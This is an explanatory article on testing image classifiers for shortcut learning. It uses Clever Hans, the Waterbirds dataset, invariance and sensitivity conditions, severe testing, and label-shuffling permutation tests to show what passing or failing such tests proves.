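# Necessary-condition tests for shortcut learning in vision models

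## Shortcuts, core features and what is being claimed about a model

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its task through a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives several examples. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them in other places. Another detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Such models do well only while the cue accompanies the right answer. Researchers cannot explain every decision of a large network, but they can work out what would have to be true of the model if it relied on the right features, and then test whether it is true.

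Psychologists ran checks of this kind on animals long before anyone ran them on software. In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Hans was famous for answering questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping his hoof. A commission found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. Oskar Pfungst reasoned in *Clever Hans* that if the horse could read and add, he would still answer correctly when nobody present knew the answer. So Pfungst showed him number cards that no person in the tent could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such trials, against 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men shared their numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or strange surroundings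 could not explain the failures.

Pfungst then looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could also produce the effect on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

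The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small to block Hans's view reliably. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which gave the supposedly blindfolded horse a success rate of about 53% and would have led people to conclude that he needed no visual signs. The test had little severity, meaning that a horse who depended entirely on sight could easily have passed it.

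### Training and testing an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label. Its developers collect labelled images and set some aside, usually at random. They run the rest through a neural network and change its many adjustable numbers step by step so that its outputs come closer to the labels. The rule that leads from pixels to label comes from this training rather than being written by the developers. They then measure the network's accuracy on the images they set aside.

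Testing on the held-out images can show that a network has only memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because these images come from the same source and contain the same cue. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for location. At least three rules would have solved the original task: using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images from the same source could not have shown which of these rules the network used.

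If two rules give different answers on only 5% of the images that a source produces, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and collecting more test images from it does not raise that limit. In the stars and moons example, position and shape always predicted the same label.

### The Waterbirds data

The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study reliance on backgrounds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of an existing collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, the background matches the bird type about 95% of the time. *ExMap* (2024) gives the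 size of each group, meaning each combination of bird type and background.

| Group | Training images | Answer of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It would score the same on any test set with the same mix. The same rule scores 50% on a balanced test set, where half the birds of each type stand on the wrong background, and 0% on the two mismatched groups alone.

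The published test set is balanced across backgrounds within each bird type. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data when they calculate average accuracy, so the background-only rule would still score 95%. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately.

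The network they trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group. That group must be one of the mismatched ones, since 60% on either of the large groups would have pulled the average well below 97%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 240 mismatched ones, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

*AIM* (2025) explains that researchers use both the 95% set and a harsher version in which bird and background match in every training image. Nothing in the 100% version's training data favours the bird over the background, since a rule based on either fits perfectly. Which rule the network learns therefore depends on something other than the labels.

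### Features, reliance and representation

A *core feature*, which some authors call task-relevant structure, is a property of the image that makes the label correct. In the Waterbirds dataset, it is the bird's appearance. A *spurious feature*, such as the water behind a gull, is correlated with the label in the training data but does not make it correct. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and works only while that correlation holds. Because a shortcut is part of the model rather than the data, a model trained on a dataset with many spurious features does not necessarily learn a shortcut.

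A model *relies* on a feature to the extent that changing the feature, with all else fixed, changes the model's output. Reliance comes in degrees. The network that scored 60.0% on its worst group was not following the background alone, which would have given it 0%, but it was also some way from following the bird alone. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the training method significantly changes how much a vision transformer, a common type of image network, relies on core and non-core features of the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection.

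Reliance is different from representation. A network *represents* a feature if one can read the feature off its internal activations, whether or not the output depends on it. A network might represent the shape of a bird's bill accurately and still base its output on the water. Deep Feature Reweighting, a repair method, assumes that the network has learned both features and mainly uses the spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out that this assumption is substantial and still lacks a theoretical justification.

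### What "spurious" means

Researchers do not agree on what makes a feature spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers and sorted the reasons they gave for calling a correlation spurious. A paper could give several reasons. The most common, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation does not generalise to new data. In 36% the reason was that the feature was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that using it was harmful, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Only 4% used the definition from statistics, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

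For tests on vision models, three of these senses matter most.

- **Not causal.** *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a shortcut in this sense as a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and therefore unreliable once the process that generates the data changes.
- **Not stable across settings.** *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is not about images, has a formal version. During training the spurious feature carries information about the label beyond what the core feature carries, and during deployment it carries none.
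- **Not what people intended.** *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts from the features that count as relevant for solving the task in the intended way, and calls any other correlation with the label spurious.

The same feature can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Real ducks will still be on water in next year's photographs, so the background is a fairly stable cue for someone who will only use the classifier on ordinary wildlife pictures, but not for someone who expects birds in odd places. Under the intended sense, it is spurious for both users, because the developers wanted a judgement about the bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if they had asked for the habitat instead, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Under the formal definition of stability,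 the background does not strictly count as spurious if the bird's appearance completely determines the label, because the background then adds no information even in training.

Researchers therefore have to specify which sense they are testing. If a bird classifier that relies on the background keeps its accuracy on a new set of wildlife photographs, that is decent evidence that its cues are stable across the original and new photographs, but no evidence that it uses the bird itself.

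### Why networks take shortcuts

A network can use the background in the 95% version of Waterbirds even though the bird is the better guide to the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

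They varied the two independently. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. A standard image network tended to rely on the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable clue. They also trained networks on Waterbirds images. As they raised the background's predictivity while holding the bird's at 0.99, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell where they disagreed. Both changes were far larger than they would be for a statistically optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or dropping its colour brought accuracy on the disagreeing images back up. A background usually fills most of the picture, which probably explains much of why networks use it so readily.

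The comparison with an optimal classifier matters because using a spurious feature can improve predictions when the core feature is noisy. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the optimal classifier as shortcut bias. In a simplified mathematical setting, they also proved that a linear network is not biased towards the more available feature, while a network with the usual nonlinear units is.

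Timing also seems to matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model and in experiments, that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones early in training. The Waterbirds results fit this. After one pass through the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' network had 6.7% accuracy on its worst group, close to the 0% of a pure background rule. After 300 passes, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, while its average accuracy had risen only from 93.8% to 97.3%.

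### Three claims about a model

The claim that a model "looks at the right thing" may mean that it uses the core feature, that it does not use a particular spurious feature, or that it uses no spurious features. Evidence for one of these claims can provide no support for another.

Evidence that a model uses the core feature does not rule out that it also uses a shortcut. The Waterbirds network was 60% accurate on a group where the background always pointed to the wrong answer, so it must have used something else, most likely the bird. But its accuracy on that group was 37 points below its average, probably because it also used the background, although the shortage of training examples in that group may account for part of the gap.

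Showing that a model ignores one spurious feature does not show that it uses the core feature. Pfungst established that Hans did not depend on sound, because the questioner could stay silent throughout and still get correct answers, but this was not evidence that Hans could count. Similarly, a bird classifier might ignore the background completely and rely on a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds.

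The claim that a model uses no spurious feature is much harder to support, because a researcher can only test for cues that somebody has thought of. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour. This puzzled the experimenters, who knew that rats have poor colour vision but had not realised that the rats were smelling the paint.

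## What passing or failing a necessary condition proves

If a bird classifier relies on the bird, its answer should change when someone replaces the gull in a photograph with a warbler and leaves the water unchanged. The example is from Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. If the answer stays the same in picture after picture, the classifier does not rely on the bird in pictures of that kind. If the answer changes, the classifier may be relying on the bird, or on something else that the replacement altered, such as the amount of white in the middle of the picture.

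A *necessary condition* of a claim is something that must hold if the claim is true. Let R be the claim that a model relies on the core feature, and O an observation that R implies. R is false if O is absent, but observing O doesn't prove R, because a model that relies on a shortcut can also produce O.

In practice, R implies O only under further assumptions, A. In the gull example, one of these is that the replacement left no strange outline around the warbler. A failure therefore shows that at least one of R and A is false.

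Ordinary accuracy scores also need added assumptions to support a conclusion. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A the assumptions and I the conclusion. To conclude that a model will do equally well on new images from the same source, we must assume that the test images played no part in building the model, that they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that there are enough of them. None of these assumptions is about which features the model uses, so even if they all hold, a high score does not show what the model relies on.

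### Five conditions

In the table below, f is the model, X is an image and f(X) is the model's output for that image. C is the core feature and Z is a spurious feature. X(z) is the image we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. X(c) is defined the same way for C.

| Condition | Exact statement | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The accuracy of f exceeds the best accuracy that models reach on the same task without C | The model uses the core feature |
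| Mismatch | Among images with the same correct label, f is equally accurate for every value of Z | The model does not use Z |
| Invariance | f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ | The model does not use Z |
| Sensitivity | f(X(c)) ≠ f(X(c′)) whenever c and c′ call for different labels | The model uses the core feature |
| Internal use | A readout recovers C from the activations h(X), and disabling C in h(X) changes the output | The model uses the core feature |

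No finite list of tests can prove that a model uses no spurious features, but a single failure of invariance can disprove that claim.

The baseline matters because a high score can be easy to get. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time without looking at the scan. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) describes another baseline, from the nineteenth century. Dr Playfair had found a formula connecting the specific gravities of elements with their atomic weights. C. S. Peirce paired the specific gravity of each element with the atomic weight of a different one, so that any agreement had to be a coincidence, and found about as many agreements as Playfair had.

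The baseline condition is necessary for treating the score as evidence that a classifier relies on the right feature, but a classifier can rely on that feature and still fail the condition. In the version of Waterbirds where bird and background always match, a background-only rule scores 100%. A classifier that relied entirely on the bird could not beat that score on matching images, so it would fail.

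The mismatch condition concerns a particular cue, but the results can also support the claim that the model uses the core feature. The Waterbirds network's 60% accuracy on its worst group supported that claim.

Researchers need both invariance and sensitivity tests. A classifier that labels every image "waterbird" is invariant to the background but also insensitive to the bird. A classifier that uses both the bird and the background may pass the sensitivity test but fail the invariance test.

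The internal condition has two parts because a network can represent a feature without using it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to turn a vague claim about a network's internals into a testable one. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to some feature, and goes through four versions of the hypothesis:

- Very weak: such neurons are the foundation of how the network functions. Nobody could say what would refute this.
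- Weak: if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This could turn out to be false, but finding the neurons would not show that the network needs them.
- Average: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- Strong: disabling neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead spreads the feature across many neurons, disabling that combined pattern should do more damage than disabling single neurons.

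In a strong necessary-condition test, researchers predict which images the model should do worse on, by how much, and what should happen if a rival explanation is true. For a bird classifier, they might predict that disabling the pattern for bill shape lowers accuracy most on birds that are hard to tell apart by any other feature.

### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the invariance condition. It calls a predictor *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, with probability one, changing Z alone leaves the output the same, whichever two values of Z are compared. The paper's examples are texts. For instance, a program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive should give the same answer if someone changes "Mexican" to "Indian".

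Ordinary data contain only one version of each image. A dataset might include a photo of a gull on a lake, but not one of the same gull in the same pose in a forest. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what invariance implies about data that people can collect, and found that the implications depend on the data's causal structure.

If the label causes the appearance of the input, as a bird's species causes its plumage, then an invariant predictor's output must be statistically independent of Z among inputs with the same label. For a classifier with two labels, this is the mismatch condition. In other cases the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful. If Z and the label are then associated only because a third factor influences both, the output must be independent of Z across all inputs, whatever their labels.

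A perfect model can fail if the wrong one of these conditions is used. Consider a classifier that correctly identifies every bird in the Waterbirds training set. It predicts "waterbird" for 1,057 of 1,241 images with water backgrounds (85%) and 56 of 3,554 with land backgrounds (2%). Overall, its output is far from independent of the background because waterbirds are usually on water in this dataset. Within each bird type, however, it is 100% accurate on both backgrounds.

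Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. First, the condition applies to groups of inputs, whereas invariance must hold for each input. If moving gulls from water to land turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy stays the same even though the background changed 20 answers. Second, independence in the data does not always rule out a causal effect, for instance if some backgrounds never appear in the data. Testing invariance itself requires images in which somebody has changed the background.

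### When a pass counts as evidence

A pass never proves reliance, so researchers need a way to judge how strongly it supports reliance. Mayo bases this judgment on the severity of the test. In her account, there is evidence for a claim to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any. She counts agreement as no evidence if the test was practically guaranteed to produce it whether or not the claim was true.

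Mayo explains in a blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), that severity applies to a particular combination of claim, test and data. The same test can be severe for one claim and useless for another. Replacing the background severely tests whether a bird classifier ignores backgrounds, but it barely tests whether the classifier ignores a photographer's signature that the editing leaves in place.

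Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of severe testing to neural networks in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*. They criticised researchers who claim that networks work the way human minds do, for example in recognising objects. They argued that severe testing is especially important for opaque models with many parameters, because such models may solve the same task in several different ways.

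In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Mayo describes an experiment in which people and networks learned to sort objects from labelled examples. The categories depended on how the parts of each object were arranged, such as which part was above which. Both people and networks did well on new objects with the same arrangements. When the researchers kept the parts but swapped their positions, people usually changed their answers and the networks did not. Passing the first test was weak evidence that the networks used the arrangement, because recognising the parts was enough to pass.

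Bowers gives a more extreme example in a comment on the same post. Centaur, a model that predicts human behaviour in psychology experiments, had outperformed existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials in a memory task, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, whereas people recall about seven. A journal editor declined to publish the result, partly because Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it was not a theory. That defence is reasonable if the claim is only that Centaur predicts behaviour in ordinary experiments, but anyone who uses it gives up the claim that Centaur remembers the way people do.

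Predictive accuracy still matters. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), a reply to a related article by Bowers and colleagues, argues that nobody can trust an explanation without prediction. A bird classifier that gets most birds wrong would be unlikely to be relying on the bird, however well it did on the other tests.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 200 bird classifiers are sound, meaning that they rely on the bird, and the other 100 rely on a shortcut. A classifier picked at random has a 50% probability of being sound.

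Now suppose that 95 of 100 sound models and 90 of 100 shortcut models would pass some test. Accuracy on held-out images from the same source might be such a test. The probability that a passing model is sound is then 95/185, or 51%. It was 50% before the test, so passing is almost no evidence that a model is sound.

Suppose instead that 90% of the sound models and only 5% of the shortcut models would pass. Then 90 sound models and 5 shortcut models pass, and the probability that a passing model is sound rises to 90/95, or about 95%.

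| Sound models that pass | Shortcut models that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | Probability of soundness after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

If p is the probability that a model is sound before the test, a is the pass rate of sound models, and b is the pass rate of shortcut models, then the probability that the model is sound after passing is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). The better test rejects more sound models than the weak one, but passing it is far more informative, because a sound model is 18 times as likely as a shortcut model to pass it, compared with 1.06 times for the weak test.

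These pass rates are hypothetical. Researchers can estimate real ones by testing models in which they have planted a shortcut, but the estimates depend on which shortcuts they plant. The 5% is an average over all the shortcut models in the collection, so a test might catch every model that uses backgrounds but miss every model that uses signatures.

Ruling out one rival to a hypothesis is not by itself good evidence for it. Mayo makes this point in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, responding to critics who define severity by comparing two hypotheses. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is hardly good evidence that 90% of swans are white. Similarly, one correct answer on an image of a bird against a mismatched background refutes the hypothesis that a classifier relies on the background alone, but does not show that it usually relies on the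 bird.

The calculation also differs from Mayo's approach. It uses the ratio between the probabilities of the observed result under two hypotheses, and she objects that this ratio stays the same when researchers try many analyses and report only the best. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent versions of the better test and reports one pass. A shortcut model has a 64% chance of passing at least one, and a sound model is almost certain to. The reported pass then raises the probability of soundness to only 61%, instead of 95%. The formula can account for selective reporting, but only if the pass rates describe everything the developer did.

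### Adding up several tests

Passing several tests can be much stronger evidence than passing one. Mayo illustrates this with her own weight. After her trip to Britain, three different scales showed that she had gained at least four pounds, but none showed any change in the weight of three copies of her book. Any one scale could have been wrong, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three were accurate for the books and wrong by a similar amount for her.

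If tests err independently, their pass rates multiply. *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (Balayla, 2020) gives the general formula for medical screening. If 90% of sound models and 5% of shortcut models pass each of two such tests, 81% of sound models and 0.25% of shortcut models would pass both. For a model initially considered equally likely to be sound or to rely on shortcuts, passing both would raise the probability that it is sound to 99.7%.

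Now suppose that both tests miss the same shortcut. The 5 shortcut models that pass the first test all use a photographer's signature in the corner of the picture. One test swaps the background and the other recolours it, but both leave the signature unchanged, so these 5 models pass both. If the same 90 sound models also pass both, the probability that a model passing both is sound stays at 95%, and further tests with the same results would not change it.

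For image classifiers, a test on photographs from a second source and a test with edited images are usually more useful together than two tests of either kind, because they are less likely to miss the same shortcuts. Similarly, in medicine, a large randomised trial found that hormone replacement therapy after menopause increased the risk of heart disease, although observational studies had repeatedly suggested that it protected women. The women who took the therapy in those studies were healthier, better educated and less obese than those who did not, and repeating the studies could not remove that difference.

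### Shortcuts that no validation data can reveal

Some shortcuts cannot be detected by any test on collected data. Oh and Jin (2026) describe three cases in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They mainly criticize scientists who explain an accurate model and then assume the explanation also describes the world, but their argument also applies to tests for shortcuts.

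One kind of shortcut relies on a *confound*, a spurious feature that predicts the label because of how the data came about, but does not predict it in data from elsewhere. For example, some networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on markers that differed between the sources of the images, and did much worse at new hospitals. More data can reveal this kind of shortcut if they come from somewhere the correlation does not hold.

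A confound that holds in every available population is harder to deal with. Suppose staff at every hospital researchers can reach always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. One model bases its diagnosis on signs of disease in the lungs, and another on the positioning. The two features indicate the same diagnosis in every available image, so the models give the same output.

To validate a model f, researchers run it on images x₁ to xₙ and compare its outputs with the correct labels y₁ to yₙ. The validation record is the list of pairs (f(xᵢ), yᵢ). If two models give the same output for every xᵢ, their records are identical, and so is anything calculated from them, including overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Adding images from another hospital does not help if the correlation between the confound and the label also holds there, because the two records remain identical.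 If the correlation breaks there, the confound was of the easier kind.

A patient who is sick but is positioned like a healthy patient could distinguish the two models. The model that uses the lungs would classify this patient as sick, while the model that uses positioning would classify them as healthy. By assumption, the collected data will contain no such patient, so researchers have to create the case. Oh and Jin suggest either editing an X-ray to add signs of the disease while keeping the positioning fixed, or finding a ward where staff position every patient identically. Both approaches require knowledge from outside the model, either of what the disease looks like on an X-ray or of where the correlation should break.

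One constructed patient is enough only because each imaginary model uses a single feature. A real network may use both and also make ordinary mistakes, so researchers would need many constructed images to measure how much it relies on each feature.

Researchers would also have to repeat the tests after retraining a model. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that agreement between models from different runs of the same learning process is a separate requirement that standard evaluation does not capture. Two training runs could produce networks with equal accuracy that rely on different features, so a test result for one does not automatically apply to the other.

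In the last case, the model gives the right answer for every possible input and uses no spurious feature, but it computes the answer differently from the process it is modelling. Oh and Jin argue that perfect predictions cannot show that the mechanisms match, since two models with different internal structures can make the same predictions. A faithful explanation describes only how the model works, so a scientist would still need independent evidence that the world works the same way.

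This matters a great deal for the claim that networks see like people, but much less for shortcut tests, because reliance concerns how a model's output changes when a feature changes. If two models give the same output for every possible image, including every edited one, they rely on the same features to the same extent. The positioning example is the dangerous one for someone testing an X-ray classifier, because its two models differ on images that could exist but that nobody has collected.

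Vandenburgh gives a small example of a model that behaves perfectly but uses an odd mechanism. The model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it receives an irrelevant input y, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The answer is always correct and never depends on y, although z does when x is 1.

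This model passes a test for invariance to y if its output is taken to be the final answer, but fails if its output is taken to be the score z. Researchers who test image classifiers face the same choice between the predicted label and the numerical score behind it. Using the score lets them detect smaller effects, but it can also flag a dependence that never changes a decision.

### When a failure is misleading

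Failing a test shows that a model does not rely on the core feature only if the test's assumptions hold. An edited image may contain visible seams, a new hospital may have blurrier scans, and a group of mismatched images may contain birds that are unusually hard to identify. In each case, a model that does rely on the core feature could still fail.

Internal tests can mislead in the same way. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a language network in which one neuron seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers disabled it and found that this barely affected the network's ability to judge sentiment. The result shows only that the network doesn't need that particular neuron. It doesn't show that the network ignores sentiment, because other neurons may carry the same information.

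Comparisons with people raise a similar problem. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* reports Firestone's argument that such comparisons are often unfair because people and networks take the tests under different conditions. If using texture helped a network classify its training images, its reliance on texture may reflect those images rather than a general difference between networks and people, though the failure would still count against that network.

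The chance that a failing model relies on a shortcut also depends on how common shortcuts are. In the worked example, a model that failed the better test had about a 10% chance of being sound. Suppose instead that 90% of the models in a collection are sound. The test still rejects 10% of the sound models and 95% of the shortcut models, so a model that fails has a 49% chance of being sound. Researchers can reduce false alarms by measuring the effect of the test itself. For edited images, they can use a *control edit*, which changes a similar amount of the picture but leaves the feature under test alone.

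Another option is to decide in advance that a failure will be inconclusive. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, does this with a test that compares how well an algorithm predicts the intended outcome and an impermissible one, such as an applicant's race. The algorithm passes only if there is good statistical evidence that it predicts the intended outcome better. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Under Coston's rules, the result for race does not prove that the algorithm was predicting race, but it leaves the developers without evidence that it was not.

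### When context is legitimate evidence

A more basic objection is that some supposedly necessary conditions are not necessary. A model that does not use the background must be invariant to it, but a model can use the bird, or classify birds well, without being invariant to the background.

Suppose a bird is so blurry that its appearance favours "landbird" by odds of 3 to 1, but it is standing on water, which is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the combined odds are 19 to 3 in favour of "waterbird", or about 86%. A person who knew these figures would be right to change their answer because of the background, as long as the figures held, but a classifier that did the same would fail an invariance test.

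Veitch and colleagues accept that analysts have to judge for their own application whether an association is spurious. Their example is using a film's genre to predict whether a review is positive, which may or may not be reasonable. Vandenburgh acknowledges in a footnote that animals and their backgrounds are not independent in nature. One possible reason to treat them as independent anyway is that someone can change either without changing the other.

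The same feature can be partly legitimate. In the positioning example, the type of X-ray, meaning the direction from which staff take the image, partly determines the patient's position. Oh and Jin count only the rest of the variation in position as a confound. A test that varied everything about the patient's position would mix the legitimate part with the confound, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

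The objection is weaker when developers expect the context to be misleading. A conservation group that wants to find birds outside their normal habitat needs a classifier that ignores the habitat, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate on blurry photographs of ordinary gulls.

### Testing without a full explanation

Researchers can use these tests to learn something about a network without understanding how it works. How useful that is depends on what people need from the model. According to *reliabilism*, a view that several philosophers have applied to machine learning, users are justified in believing a model's outputs if it is right often enough in the setting where they use it. On this view, reliance on strange features matters only if it makes the model less reliable in that setting.

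Vandenburgh argues that trusting a model requires more than this, because its users need to be able to know that its outputs are correct. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time, and a good reason for it, but does not know the time. A minute later, they would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Many philosophers therefore require knowledge to be *safe*, which means that the belief must also be true in similar situations where the person would hold it. Likewise, a classifier's output is safe only if it would also be correct in similar situations where the classifier would give the same output. A classifier that correctly labels a gull would fail this condition if it also labeled a warbler on the same water "gull".

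Tests on mismatched or edited images create these similar situations, so they can check for safety without examining the network's internals. Safety also gives a reason not to require that a model ignore y entirely. The model that calculates z = x + 0.3xy uses y but still passes, because its answers are correct whatever y is.

It is hard to decide which situations are similar. Pixel differences are a poor guide, since moving a patient by a few centimetres changes many pixels. The answer also depends on where people use the model. According to Vandenburgh, a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 could still provide knowledge where SARS is extremely rare, but not in a hospital that treats many SARS patients. Reliabilists would probably distrust the model in that hospital too, because it would be less accurate there. The two views lead to different conclusions mainly when a model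 uses a shortcut that almost never fails in practice.

Researchers who skip a full explanation lose a chance to discover cues they had not thought of. But an explanation would not show which cues are spurious. Oh and Jin point out that the explanations of the COVID-19 networks presented markers and lung opacity in the same way, and distinguishing them required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from. Leavitt and Morcos recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses that other methods can test. For example, if a heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray, researchers can edit that corner and see whether the diagnosis changes.

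## Tests with the intended signal removed or the labels shuffled

The baseline condition is that a model must beat the best score possible without the intended signal. It is usually the easiest condition to check because it requires no new or carefully edited photographs. Researchers can remove the signal from the input, for example by blanking the image, and measure how much accuracy remains. They can also leave the images alone and shuffle the labels, much as Peirce did with the atomic weights.

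### Shuffling labels by specimen

Shuffling is most useful when many images come from few sources. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis point out in *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) that this is common in biomedical research. A laboratory might photograph thousands of bacteria from ten strains and give every image of a strain the same label, such as "resistant to antibiotics". If images of each strain are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising the strains and memorising their labels, without learning what resistance looks like.

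Their test is a proof by contradiction that uses probabilities instead of certainties. It starts from the assumption that the images contain no sign of resistance. The true labels are then just one arbitrary way of dividing the strains into two groups, and a network should find other divisions about as easy to learn. The test has five steps:

1. Train a network on the true labels and record its test accuracy, T_obs.
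2. Shuffle the labels among the strains, so that all images of a strain still share a label.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled labels and record how accurately it predicts them on the test images. Call this T_π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible assignment of labels to strains, or for a large random sample of them.
5. Calculate p = (number of assignments with T_π ≥ T_obs) / (number of assignments).

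A low p-value is evidence against the starting assumption. A high one means that many arbitrary groupings would have produced an equally good score.

The M assignments counted include the true one, so p cannot be lower than 1/M. Two labels can be assigned to ten strains, five strains each, in 252 ways, so the minimum is about 0.004. The practical minimum is often twice that, because swapping the two labels throughout leaves the grouping unchanged, and a network should learn the swapped labels equally well.

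To check that the test works, Wadduwage and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and treated each of the ten digits as a specimen. They put 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. They then added a real difference between the groups by rotating the digits 0 to 4. A small convolutional network, a standard type of image network, gave these results:

| Rotation of digits 0 to 4 | Accuracy | p |
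|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 0.91 |
| 5° | 98.9% | 0.73 |
| 10° | 99.7% | 0.008 |
| 45° | 99.9% | 0.008 |

Without rotation, the network reached 98.5% accuracy on a meaningless grouping, and 91% of all groupings scored at least as high. The 10-degree rotation raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the true grouping then scored higher than almost all the others.

The same test casts doubt on some real results. In one task, a network had to tell antibiotic-resistant from wild-type bacteria in microscope images of ten strains. It was right 72% of the time, well above chance, but nearly a third of the groupings did at least as well (p = 0.31). Telling two species apart gave a similar accuracy, 77%, but a p-value of 0.048.

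With few specimens, the test can be almost useless. Another task used light spectra from two strains of methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* and three susceptible ones. The labels can be assigned to five strains in only ten ways, so p could not have fallen below 0.1 however strong the signal was. The p-values were between 0.8 and 1.0. They give no reason to trust the 70% to 80% accuracies, but they are only weak evidence that the spectra contain no sign of resistance.

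### What the shuffling test cannot tell

The shuffling test evaluates a dataset together with a training procedure, and it provides little information about any one finished model. The network that a hospital would use provides a single number, T_obs, and all the other networks are trained only for comparison.

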